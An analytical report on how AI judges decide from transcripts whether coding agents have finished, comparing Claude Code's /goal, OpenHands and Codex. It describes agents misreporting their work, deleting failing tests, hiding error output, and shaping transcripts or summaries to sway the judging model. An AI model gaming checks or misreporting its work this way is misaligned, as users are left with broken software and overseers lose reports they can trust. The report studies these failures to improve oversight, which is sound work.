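# What a language model can verify when it judges from a transcript whether an AI agent's task is done

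## How a judge decides that an agent is finished, and three ways the verdict can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model can output a request to open a file, change it or run a command, and the program carries out the request and returns the result as text. Coding agents write and repair software this way, and some now work for hours without a person watching. Several tools use a second language model to decide when the work is finished. In the simplest design, this second model only reads the record of the conversation and returns a verdict. The verdict's reliability depends on what that record contains.

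### Turns and transcripts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The program sends the user's request to the model along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model writes a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", instead of requesting another tool call, and control returns to the user. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn. In this report, the worker is the agent that does the task.

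The transcript contains the user's messages, the worker's messages, its tool calls and the outputs they returned. Some of these entries are stronger evidence than others. Tool output comes from a command or program, so a line reporting three failed tests normally means that a test program ran and counted three failures. If the worker writes that the tests passed, the model generated that claim, and nothing in the basic loop checks it. Much of the work also stays outside the transcript. As Bolin points out, a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that code enters the transcript only where the worker displays it. Long conversations lose further detail because a model can take in only so much text at once. Codex, for example, replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

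### Who decides that the work is done

Usually the agent doing the work decides when it is finished. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a request for a like button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a result it has judged to work, and the user then checks it by hand. This is fine for a short task, but on longer ones a premature stop can go unnoticed. VentureBeat's article on the problem opens with a case in which an agent migrated a codebase and the automated checks appeared to pass, but it took days to discover that several pieces had never been compiled.

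Asking an agent to grade its own work more carefully does not help much. In a March 2026 engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. The engineer who ran these trials therefore used a separate agent as the judge. It was also lenient at first, but making it sceptical was far easier than making the builder critical of its own output. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison, though practitioners elsewhere have reached the same view. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr, for example, told VentureBeat that you cannot trust a model "to judge its own homework".

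The user writes a completion condition, a statement of what must be true before the agent may stop. After each turn, a judge decides whether the condition is met, and if it isn't, the agent takes another turn. A transcript judge decides from the transcript alone. Claude Code's /goal command uses this kind of judge, which Anthropic describes as a fresh model that neither runs commands nor reads files. A judge with tools can open files, run commands or query the system before it decides. A command check uses no language model. It runs a script and takes the verdict from the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible but reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee. It says that model judges can handle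 open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones.

Any of these judges can err in two directions. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a login page, on the condition that all forty login tests pass. The worker runs only the twelve tests in one file, sees them pass and reports that the login tests are fine. If the judge returns "met" while a test in another file fails, that is a false accept, which ends the loop and leaves the user with broken software. Now suppose the worker runs all forty tests and they pass, but in a quiet mode that prints nothing on success. If the judge finds no result and returns "not met", that is a false reject. This usually only adds another turn, in which the worker can rerun the tests with the output showing, but after repeated false rejects the worker may keep changing code that was already right.

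### Three gaps between the work and the verdict

The transcript may not reflect the world. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the system. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript and outcome can differ even if the agent makes no false statement. For example, a test program that accidentally runs against an old copy of the code prints the same success message as one that runs against the new copy.

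A judge may also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. In early runs of the system described in the March 2026 post, the Anthropic engineer watched the judge identify real defects, conclude they were minor, and approve the work. That judge could click through the running application, so lack of access did not cause the error. A transcript judge can make the same kind of mistake when one failed test appears in the middle of nine hundred lines of output. Better models and better instructions reduce these errors. The engineer read the judge's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a human reading, and rewrote the prompt, and after several rounds found the grading reasonable.

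Finally, the verdict can be wrong because the condition doesn't match what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a benchmark of simulated customer service, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but, in the company's view, served the user better than the expected answer would have. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location.

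Both of those cases penalise acceptable work, but unacceptable work can also be accepted. If the worker on the login page deletes every failing test, all the remaining tests pass. The condition then holds unless it also requires that there be forty tests. A verdict of "met" is therefore correct, not a false accept, even though the user is worse off than before. A more accurate judge would return the same verdict, so the wording of the condition has to change.

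### What no transcript judge can tell apart

However capable a judge is, it cannot distinguish two states of the world that produce the same transcript. Suppose that in one state all forty login tests pass, and in the other, one test that the worker never ran fails. If the messages, tool calls and outputs are the same in both, the judge receives the same input and must return the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict if its answers vary at random. Any given verdict is therefore wrong in one of the two states.

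How much error this causes depends on how often each state occurs. Let P(done, t) be the probability that a run produces transcript t and the condition holds, and P(not done, t) the probability that it produces t and the condition does not hold. A judge that answers "met" on t is wrong in the second group of runs, and one that answers "not met" is wrong in the first. A judge that answers "met" with probability q has an error on t of

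q × P(not done, t) + (1 − q) × P(done, t).

This is a weighted average of the two probabilities, so it cannot fall below the smaller one. Adding up over all transcripts gives a floor:

error rate ≥ the sum over t of min(P(done, t), P(not done, t)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error rate. In the University of Rochester lecture *Bayes Classification*, Duan (2025) derives it by taking the probability of the less probable class at each observation as the error and averaging over observations. Davenport and Romberg (2017) state in their lecture notes the theorem that no classifier makes fewer mistakes than the one that always picks the most probable class given what it observes.

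The following probabilities are made up, for runs of the login task that end in one of three transcripts.

| Transcript | P(done, t) | P(not done, t) | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full test output, all forty pass | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: the worker writes that all tests pass, with no output | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| C: full test output, one test fails | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

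The 0.02 in row A represents runs against an old copy of the code, and the 0.01 in row C represents a sound test that failed once because of a network fault. The best possible judge accepts A and B and rejects C, but it is still wrong in 16% of runs. Nearly all of these errors come from B, where the judge's only evidence is the worker's claim.

A sceptical judge that also rejects B makes more mistakes in total, on 23% of runs, but its false accepts drop from 15% of runs to 2% while its false rejects rise from 1% to 21%. That is the better policy once a false accept is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false reject (0.20 divided by 0.13), as it often will be in unattended coding. But scepticism only replaces false accepts with false rejects. To lower the floor, the transcripts have to change. If the workers in row B ran all forty tests in view and the output was accurate each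 time, their 0.20 of finished runs would move to row A and their 0.13 of unfinished runs to row C, and the floor would drop to 3%. Giving the judge tools has a similar effect, because the sum then covers everything the judge observes, including the output of its own commands. Shortening the conversation can only raise the floor or leave it unchanged, because it can merge transcripts that the judge could otherwise have told apart.

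The argument applies even though real transcripts run to thousands of lines and hardly ever match word for word. It depends on whether an unfinished state could also have produced a given transcript, and how probable that is. If workers tend to hedge when they have skipped a test, the hedging is part of the transcript, and a capable judge can use it. The floor is the error that remains after the judge has used every such clue.

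In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same difficulty with people as the judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In their example, an agent installs software and can send error messages to a location that discards them. A person who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If people take the absence of errors as a good sign, training teaches the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues add that an ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves would value that behaviour correctly on average, even without observing anything. But a completion judge has to assess a single run, and it cannot determine whether that run finished the task from knowing that 61% of runs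 do.

### Goodhart's law when the loop runs until approval

The table treats the worker's habits as fixed, but a loop that continues until the judge approves puts pressure on them. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it, and who accepts every state in which the proxy passes a threshold. The completion loop closely fits this model. The user's aim is the goal, the judge's approval is the proxy, and the loop stops at the first state that wins approval. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that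 often occur together.

In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the loop, the judge can wrongly accept unfinished work each time it checks, and one false accept ends the run. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of unfinished states and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false accept in twenty turns is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probability would be lower if errors repeated from turn to turn, but Manheim and Garrabrant hold that with an inexact measure some divergence of this kind "cannot be avoided".

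Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A judge that did well on five-turn transcripts may do badly at the fortieth turn, after a long series of rejected attempts unlike anything its developers tested.

In the causal variant, an intervention raises the proxy without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but padding an answer does not improve it. Similarly, detailed completion reports may tend to accompany finished work, but if the judge rejects a report as too thin, the worker can add detail without changing the code.

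Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals. A worker whose goal has become the judge's approval could suppress a failing test's output or write passages meant to sway the judge, deliberately producing a transcript that could come from either finished or unfinished work.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. None of the published work described here measures how often such discrepancies occur for completion judges. In the Anthropic post of March 2026, the engineer saw hints of both effects while a judge scored successive versions of a web page. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, a phrase in the criteria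 about "museum quality" pulled the designs towards one look, and the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one.

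## Claude Code's /goal: a judge that reads the conversation and has no tools

The /goal command in Claude Code runs this kind of loop, with a transcript judge deciding whether the task is done. The Claude Code changelog lists the command under May 11, 2026, and Anthropic's weekly release summary, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026), gives the version as 2.1.139. A user types /goal followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The worker starts immediately, with the condition as its instruction, and keeps taking turns until the judge's verdict ends the loop or something else interrupts it.

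### From the end of a turn to the verdict

/goal is a hook, which is a script or model query that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each tool call or after each file edit. A Stop hook runs whenever the worker finishes responding, and Anthropic warns that this can happen before the task is complete. Most hooks run a script, but a prompt-based hook sends a prompt to a language model, which replies once and has no tools. Anthropic describes /goal as a built-in shortcut for a prompt-based Stop hook that applies to one session, so the user doesn't have to write any configuration.

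At the end of a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to what Anthropic calls the "small fast model", which also handles background tasks such as writing session titles. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the judge sees them only once the worker has stopped. VentureBeat's description of the evaluator coming in "after every step" therefore suggests more frequent checks than there are.

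The judge returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason. If the verdict is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it in the transcript as achieved. If it is "not yet met", the worker takes another turn, using the reason as guidance. The judge returns "impossible" when it concludes that the condition can never hold, perhaps because the tests depend on a service that has shut down. Claude Code then clears the goal and records a failure with the reason.

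A wrong verdict of "impossible" ends a run that could have succeeded. It does less harm than a false accept, because the transcript records a failure and the user knows to look into it. But the judge's evidence will often be the worker's own explanation of why it is stuck, and a worker that gives up too early may still give a convincing one.

The loop can also end without a verdict. If the worker keeps answering the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops, prints a warning and returns control to the user with the goal still set. Anthropic doesn't say how many turns this takes, but it gives a cap of eight consecutive continuations for Stop hooks in general, and any tool call resets that count. The guard only detects a lack of tool use, so a worker that runs one pointless command per turn would never trigger it. Some errors that the user has to fix, such as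 an exhausted credit balance, also end the loop, but they clear the goal.

Claude Code postpones the judgment while background work is running. The worker can start a long test run as a background command, or hand part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. If either is still running when the turn ends, Claude Code skips the judge for that turn. When the result arrives, Claude Code delivers it to the worker as a new turn, then calls the judge at the end of the next turn that finishes with nothing running. Without this rule, the judge would often read a transcript in which a test run had started but not yet returned a result. A check-in is due if the wait reaches 30 minutes. In it, Claude Code lists the running tasks and asks the worker to fix or stop any that are stuck.

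Since August 2026, Claude, the worker, may also be able to propose a verifiable completion condition for the user to accept or decline. This comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), a third-party record of releases, and Anthropic doesn't mention it on its page about /goal. A user who accepts such proposals without much thought lets the worker set the standard for its own work.

### Five transcripts for one condition

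Anthropic gives "All tests in test/auth pass" as an example of a condition that works, because the worker runs the tests and the result appears in the transcript. How well it works in a particular run depends on exactly what appears there. Suppose test/auth is a folder of forty login tests and the worker has just stopped.

In the best case, the worker's last action was to run every test in the folder, and the transcript contains the command, the names of all forty tests and a line reporting forty passes. Because the command appears next to its output, the judge can distinguish a test run from a command that merely prints the words "40 passed". It can't see which copy of the code the test program loaded, and it can't confirm that forty is the right number unless an earlier run or a file listing gives the original count. If the worker deleted a failing test with its editing tool, the transcript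 shows the deletion, but if a script removed the test, the transcript may contain only the script's name. "Met" is still the right verdict, because the remaining doubts are small and another turn would do little to remove them.

Suppose the worker ends with "All tests in test/auth now pass", but the conversation contains no test run. The judge can verify only that the worker wrote this. The claim may be true, and the worker may not be at fault for the missing output. Setting a goal doesn't change the worker's permissions, so if the user has refused the test command, the worker can only reason about the code. The judge should return "not yet met" and use its reason to request the output, which adds one turn if the claim is true. But Anthropic's /goal page doesn't specify how the judge should treat an unsupported claim. According to the page, the judge assesses the condition against what the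 worker has "surfaced in the conversation", and a bare sentence arguably fits that description.

When a subagent runs the tests, its report comes back to the main conversation as the result of a tool call, so its claims look like tool output even though a language model wrote them. The actual test output stays in the subagent's own transcript, which Anthropic says Claude Code stores separately.

The third transcript contains complete, genuine test output reporting forty passes, but the worker then tidied up a function in the login code before stopping. The judge can see that the edit came after the test run, and it can read the edit and guess whether it was harmless. It can't know, because the tests ran on an earlier version of the code. "Not yet met" is the right verdict here too, since rerunning the tests takes little effort. A careless judge could easily miss the problem, because only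 the order of events shows that the output is out of date.

Some later changes leave no trace in the conversation, so the judge can't detect them. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a recipe that reformats every file the worker edits, and Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation when the reformatting succeeds. A background process or a colleague working in the same folder could also change the code after the last test run.

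A run that tests nothing can also look like a success. If the worker mistypes the folder's name, the test program may find no tests, report zero failures and, depending on its settings, exit with the code for success. "All tests pass" is literally true when there are no tests, so a judge might accept it. The judge can see the problem if the output includes a count. It is harder to notice that the worker ran the wrong tests, for example by filtering for the word "auth" and running twelve tests from a neighbouring folder. File paths in the output would reveal the mistake. If the output is only "12 passed", the judge can't tell that this is the wrong number unless it has seen that test/auth holds forty tests. A project with only twelve tests in test/auth could produce the same transcript, so a judge that relies on the transcript can't decide both cases correctly.

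Finally, the judge may not see the full output. The worker might ask for only the last few lines to keep the conversation short. Claude Code can also shorten long output from a failed command, replacing the middle with a marker that gives the number of characters removed, according to Anthropic. It also saves tool results of more than 50,000 characters to disk, where the worker can open them but the judge can't. Anthropic lowered this limit from 100,000 characters in February 2026, according to its changelog.

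The verdict then depends on which part of the output survives. Most test programs print their totals at the end, so output that has lost its middle may still include "40 passed, 0 failed", which is enough. If the totals are gone, a page of individual passes proves little, since the failures may be in the missing part. The exit code can also mislead. When the worker pipes test output through a command that keeps only the last lines, the shell normally returns that second command's exit code, which signals success even if tests failed.

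Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, causes a similar loss. Anthropic warns that compaction can drop important details but doesn't say on the /goal page whether the judge receives the original conversation or the summary. If it receives the summary, full test output from an early turn may be reduced to a sentence saying that the tests passed, which is no better evidence than the worker's unsupported claim.

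### A turn limit that the worker counts

To keep a goal from running indefinitely, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The judge interprets this clause as part of the condition, so it is not a hard limit. The worker reports its progress against the clause each turn, and the judge decides from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. If the worker miscounts the turns, for example after compaction has removed the early ones, it can stop too soon or run past the limit.

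Claude Code keeps a count of evaluated turns, which the user can see by typing /goal with no condition. This count can differ from the worker's because Claude Code doesn't evaluate turns that end with background work still running. It also resets the count when a user resumes a closed session, though it restores the condition. Anthropic's description of the clause doesn't suggest that the judge receives this count. A time limit has the same weakness, since the judge may have little evidence of how much time has passed unless the worker runs a command that prints the time.

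The clause also changes the meaning of "met". If the condition is that all the tests pass or twenty turns have gone by, it is met after twenty turns even if some tests still fail. By the rules above, Claude Code would then record the goal as achieved. The user has to read the judge's reason to find out which half of the condition was met. Claude Code shows each verdict in the transcript, and the user can open the reason with a keystroke.

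### The judge's reason as an instruction

When the judge answers "not yet met", its reason goes back to the worker. Anthropic calls this reason guidance on the /goal page, and writes in its guide to hooks that the worker uses it "as its next instruction". The worker learns what the judge found lacking, and therefore what would satisfy the judge.

This is often what the user would want. If the worker has only claimed that the tests pass, and the judge replies that the conversation contains no test output, the obvious next step is to run the tests. The next verdict then rests on better evidence, and the worker can also see any failures. This kind of feedback can lower the error floor described in the previous section.

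The worker can respond to an objection by changing the code or by adding to the transcript. If the judge's reason is "the test for expired passwords fails", the worker will probably try to fix the code. If the reason is "no evidence that the tests ran", the worker can add strong or weak evidence. It could run the full test folder, but it could also run only the three tests it expects to pass, display a log file from an earlier run, or write a longer and more confident summary. Any of these might win approval, and none requires an intention to deceive. A worker that has had four reports rejected will naturally vary the fifth, and the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a version.

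Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how far this happens with /goal. The effect is probably weak when the judge's feedback is a specific request, such as for the output of a named command, and stronger when it is a general request for more assurance. The user's condition influences which kind of request is likely.

### Small errors over twenty turns

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else seems to have published a false-accept rate for the /goal judge, and there seems to be no well-documented bug report of the judge wrongly returning "met". The figures below are therefore assumptions that show how errors accumulate, not estimates of how often this judge errs.

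Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of a false accept each time the worker stops with unfinished work, and that the worker does this twenty times. If the errors are independent, the calculation from the previous section puts the chance of at least one false accept at

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

To keep this total at 5%, the error rate per turn would have to be about 0.26%. The total grows with the number of times the worker stops before the task is done, not with the hours it works. The judge has no chance to make a false accept if the worker runs all night and stops only when the task is complete, but it has dozens if the worker stops after every small step.

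The judge's errors are not independent across turns, however, because the same model reads the same condition each time, and each transcript contains nearly everything in the previous one. If the judge notices a failing test on one turn, it will probably notice it on the next, and if it misunderstands the condition, it will probably keep misunderstanding it. Much of the variation in errors is therefore between tasks, since the judge handles some conditions well and others badly.

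This lowers the total. Let p be the false-accept rate per turn in a particular run, and let it differ from run to run. Over n unfinished turns, the chance of at least one false accept is

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ],

where E stands for the average over runs. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, this can never exceed 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ, which is the figure for independent errors at the average rate. For example, if the rate is 20% in a tenth of runs and zero in the rest, the average is still 2% per turn, but the chance of a false accept over twenty turns is about 10% instead of 33%. In the extreme case, where the judge is always wrong on 2% of tasks and never on the others, the total is just 2%.

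That helps on average, but not for a user with one of the difficult conditions. In the tenth of runs where the false-accept rate is 20% per turn, the chance of a false accept within twenty turns is about 99%, so running the same judge repeatedly doesn't protect that user.

Feedback could instead raise the total. The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same within a run, but the worker keeps revising its reports in response to the judge's objections, and the later ones may be harder to see through. If the rate is 2% on the first ten turns and 5% on the next ten, and the errors are otherwise independent, the total rises from 33% to about 51%. We can't tell without measurements whether this outweighs the effect of repeated errors. Measuring it would not be very hard, because Claude Code already records each verdict, and a researcher could compare the verdict with the state of the code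 at every stop.

Repetition affects false rejects too. A judge that overlooks the totals in a long output will probably overlook them again if the worker reruns the same command. If false rejects were independent, they would hardly matter, since a judge that wrongly rejects finished work 10% of the time would do so twice in a row only 1% of the time. The judge's reason helps because it hints at what the judge failed to find, and the worker can then display just that part.

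### Why use a judge without tools?

The strongest argument for this design is that many premature stops are visible in the conversation. A worker migrating thirty files may convert the first ten, write a summary that lists the twenty still to do, and stop. The judge can compare that summary with the condition and send the worker back without opening any files, so the user doesn't have to type "continue".

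The judge is also a different model call from the one that did the work. Anthropic presents this as the main difference from auto mode, where Claude Code approves tool calls without asking the user but the worker still decides when it has finished. The Anthropic engineer's experience in the previous section supports separating the judge from the worker, but not withholding tools from the judge, because that judge could operate the application it was grading. The /goal judge makes a separate assessment, but mostly from evidence the worker selected.

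Anthropic says the judge's token use is typically negligible compared with the worker's. A single reply from a small model is also quick, and the judge can't break anything because it can't run commands. Claude Code also offers hooks whose judge can open files and run commands, but Anthropic labels them experimental and recommends ordinary script hooks for production use.

For a condition like the one about test/auth, a script may well be the better choice. A user can write a Stop hook that runs the forty tests whenever the worker stops and sends it back to work if any fail. The user can then leave to /goal the requirements that are hard to express in a script, such as whether the work meets every criterion in a design document. Because the script reruns the tests each time, unsupported claims, late edits and shortened output don't affect its result. A mistyped folder name would still give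 a wrong result, as it does with the judge.

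## OpenHands and Codex: a judge told to demand evidence, and an agent that audits itself

Anthropic doesn't specify how its /goal judge should treat a claim that no output supports. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, tells its judge to look for evidence. OpenAI's Codex has no separate judge and lets the working agent decide whether the task is done. Both products also call the feature /goal.

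### OpenHands: a second model looks for proof in the transcript

VascoSch92 (2026) added the loop in June 2026, in *feat(sdk): add /goal SDK core (judge-driven goal-completion loop)*, because an agent could finish a turn without anything checking that the goal was done. In the version described in OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, the worker receives the objective and works until it signals that it has finished. A program then converts the conversation to plain text, labels each entry with its role, and sends it with the objective to a second model, the judge. The judge has to find "authoritative evidence" of completion, such as file contents, command output or test results, but it can't open files or run tests itself.

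The judge replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that the whole objective is provably done, a yes-or-no field called "complete", and a short description of what is missing. If "complete" is true, the loop ends. Otherwise the program sends the description to the worker and starts another run. As OpenHands describes it, the score doesn't affect this decision, so a judge could end the loop with a score of 0.6. Developers can call the judge separately and set a stricter threshold, but they would first need to know whether a score of 0.95 means the judge is right 95% of the time, and OpenHands gives no figures on this.

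By default, the program stops after ten audits and returns "capped" instead of "complete". This is firmer than a turn limit written into a Claude Code condition, because a program counts the audits and the user can tell whether a run succeeded or ran out of attempts. The cap also limits the chance of a false accept, which grows with each check. If errors are independent and occur at the 2% rate assumed earlier, ten checks of unfinished work have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false accept. However, the judge can't return a verdict of "impossible", so a hopeless task can use up all ten audits.

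If the program can't read the judge's reply as JSON, it treats the work as incomplete. An AI reviewer tested this on the pull request by scripting the judge's first reply as "not json at all". The program recorded a score of zero and told the worker the goal was not yet complete because it could not parse the verdict. The second scripted reply was a negative verdict, so the run reached its limit of two and ended as capped.

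This default prevents a garbled reply from ending the loop, which is sensible when false accepts do more harm than extra turns. But the worker gets a message about parsing, which contains no information about its work. The default also doesn't catch well-formed replies that are wrong, so if the judge misreads the output and returns "complete", the program accepts it.

### Can the worker finish by claiming success?

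OpenHands says that the agent "cannot finish just by claiming success", because the judge has to see the passing output first. This is a real improvement on leaving the judge to decide what evidence it needs. If the worker on the login page writes that all forty tests pass but never runs them, a judge that follows its instructions will answer "not complete" and list the test output as missing.

Saying the worker "cannot" finish by claiming success without evidence is still too strong, because the demand for evidence is an instruction to a language model. OpenHands describes no code that checks for a test run before accepting the verdict. The instruction should make such finishes less likely, but how much less depends on how reliably the judge follows it.

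The tests in the pull request don't measure this. Most of them used scripted replies for both models, so they tested the program around the judge. VascoSch92 also ran the example from the documentation, apparently with real models, since the output listed a cost of about 0.19 (presumably dollars). The task was to write a function that adds two numbers and a passing test for it. The judge accepted the work on the second audit with a score of 1.00. The posted output doesn't show why the first audit failed. The worker may have left out the test output, in which case the judge did what OpenHands intended, or the judge may have overlooked test output that was there.

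Even if the judge follows the instruction to demand evidence perfectly, it gets no more information from the transcript it has. Rejecting every unsupported claim replaces false accepts with false rejects until the worker reruns the tests and the results appear in the transcript. Workers that had already finished therefore need an extra turn.

Asking for evidence helps more when evidence is missing than when it is misleading. A judge looking for passing output can be satisfied by output that predates a late edit or comes from a run of the wrong folder. In OpenHands' example, the worker writes both the function and its test, so it could write an empty test that produces the same "1 passed" as a useful one. The judge can catch this only if the transcript includes the test's contents. OpenHands doesn't specify whether its plain-text version of the transcript keeps the details of tool calls, where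 a newly written file would normally appear. If it drops them, the judge may also see a result without the command that produced it.

OpenHands also omits the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the worker, to save tokens, on the grounds that it contains no evidence about the goal. This is usually right, but a developer who puts a rule there, such as a ban on editing existing tests, would need to repeat it in the objective for the judge to apply it.

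The judge's independence also depends on which model it uses. OpenHands recommends a separate instance for the judge, mainly to keep its costs separate, but its example uses GPT-5.5 for both roles. The judge then starts without the worker's instructions, but it may make the same mistakes. If the model tends to read "all login tests" as the tests in one file, a second copy may well do the same.

### Codex: the worker audits each requirement

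OpenAI added goal mode to Codex's command-line program in version 0.128.0. Simon Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (April 30, 2026) describes it as a loop that runs until Codex evaluates the goal as completed or uses up its token budget. The user's goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. The model doing the work ends the loop by calling the update_goal tool with the status "complete", and no second model reviews the call.

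According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, when a turn ends, the program starts another if the goal is still active and within budget, no other work is pending, and the user hasn't queued a message. According to a Chinese-language article on CSDN, a site for software developers, that analyzes the source code, the program does this by inserting a hidden message with the goal and instructions for pursuing it. The same agent receives this message in the same conversation, so it keeps what it has learned about the project, along with any mistaken conclusions.

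CSDN reproduces the instructions in English. The worker has to treat completion as unproven and break the goal into concrete requirements, including those in any files or plans the goal mentions. For each requirement, the worker identifies what would prove it and inspects the current files, test results or other sources. It then decides whether the evidence proves the requirement, contradicts it, reveals unfinished work, or is too weak or missing. If the evidence is uncertain, the requirement counts as not achieved. The developer 60ke reproduces a shorter version in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, with the same central rule: "The audit must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work."

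These instructions address most of the weaknesses in the login-test transcript. OpenAI tells the worker to rely on the current files and to use the earlier conversation only to find relevant work, so test output from before an edit shouldn't count. The worker also has to confirm that a test covers the requirement, which should keep it from using a run of twelve tests to support a claim about forty. If the end of the output is missing, the worker can rerun the command. A transcript judge would have to ask the worker to do each of these checks.

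As in OpenHands, though, a language model has to follow the instructions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, writes that each completion claim is a tool call with reasoning attached, which makes the process "externally auditable". But in the tool definition that CSDN reproduces, the call has only a status field, with no place for reasoning. The call records when the worker declared the goal complete but doesn't show that the worker carried out the audit, so a user who wants to check the audit has to read the commands that came before the call.

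The worker can also report that it is stuck. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the original design of April 2026, in which the worker could set only the status "complete". In later readings of the source, it can also set "blocked", but only after the same obstacle has recurred in three consecutive turns. This lets a stuck worker report its state accurately, and the three-turn rule discourages it from giving up at the first difficulty. Claude Code's judge, by contrast, can end a run with one verdict of "impossible".

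When a goal reaches its token limit, a program in Codex marks it as budget-limited and asks the worker to summarise its progress and the remaining work. The worker can't set this status itself, and OpenAI states that reaching the limit doesn't complete the goal.

Because the worker does the audit, the audit instructions have to stay in its context. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, warns that mid-turn compaction could remove them, and the worker might then take passing tests as proof and close the goal too early. Vaughan also reports a proposed fix that would restore the instructions and use roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. Codex stores the goal in a database and, according to CSDN, reinserts it with the instructions at the next automatic turn. That protects later turns, but a worker that closes the goal before then never receives the reminder. OpenHands avoids this problem by making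 a separate call to the judge for each audit.

### How well does the self-audit work?

There seems to be no published rate of false completion for Codex's goal mode, and the available cases are selective. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the security company's joint project with OpenAI to find bugs in open-source software. Goal mode found every Rust bug the company submitted, including two serious ones that Rust 1.98 has since fixed. Those fixes are good evidence that the bugs were real, because they came from outside the loop. But a list of successful finds doesn't show how often Codex declared a search complete when it wasn't.

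In OpenAI's example, Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper on trading strategies. It rebuilt the pricing calculations, matched a reference price and trained new versions of the strategies. The paper didn't include the original random seeds or saved models, so OpenAI calls the result a partial and approximate reproduction. The goal explicitly included a report that separated reproduced results from blocked ones. This suggests that a worker can acknowledge the limits of its evidence when asked to, though OpenAI chose the example.

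However, a worker that can test the real service may test a stand-in and count that as enough. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user asks for a warning when Codex infers completion from tests it generated itself, and for a ban on calling tests "live" when they use only mocks, which are stand-ins for real services. This is one person's account and isn't specifically about goal mode.

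### Independence and access

The table compares the two designs with Claude Code's judge, which has no tools and takes no part in the work.

| | Claude Code's /goal | OpenHands | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A fresh call to a small model | A second model, possibly the same one as the worker | The worker |
| What it sees | The conversation | A plain-text transcript without the system prompt | The conversation, plus anything it opens |
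| What it can run | Nothing | Nothing | Any command the worker may run |
| When it is unsure | Anthropic publishes no explicit rule | It must look for proof; an unreadable verdict counts as incomplete | It must treat uncertain evidence as not achieved |
| Limit enforced by a program | No general cap on turns | Ten audits by default | An optional token budget |

Access to tools can lower the error floor, while independence is supposed to reduce a judge's errors in interpreting what it sees. In the made-up login example from the first section, running every visible test lowered the floor by 13 percentage points. So a worker that always runs those tests in its self-audit could misjudge the results in up to 13% of runs and still be as accurate as a perfect judge of the original transcripts.

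But a transcript judge that makes the worker rerun the tests gets most of the same benefit a turn later. Codex's design helps more when the evidence is scattered, for example across thirty migrated files and a running service, because the worker can already locate the evidence and run the software. This is the strongest argument for letting the worker decide whether the task is done, since a judge without tools can assess only what the worker shows it.

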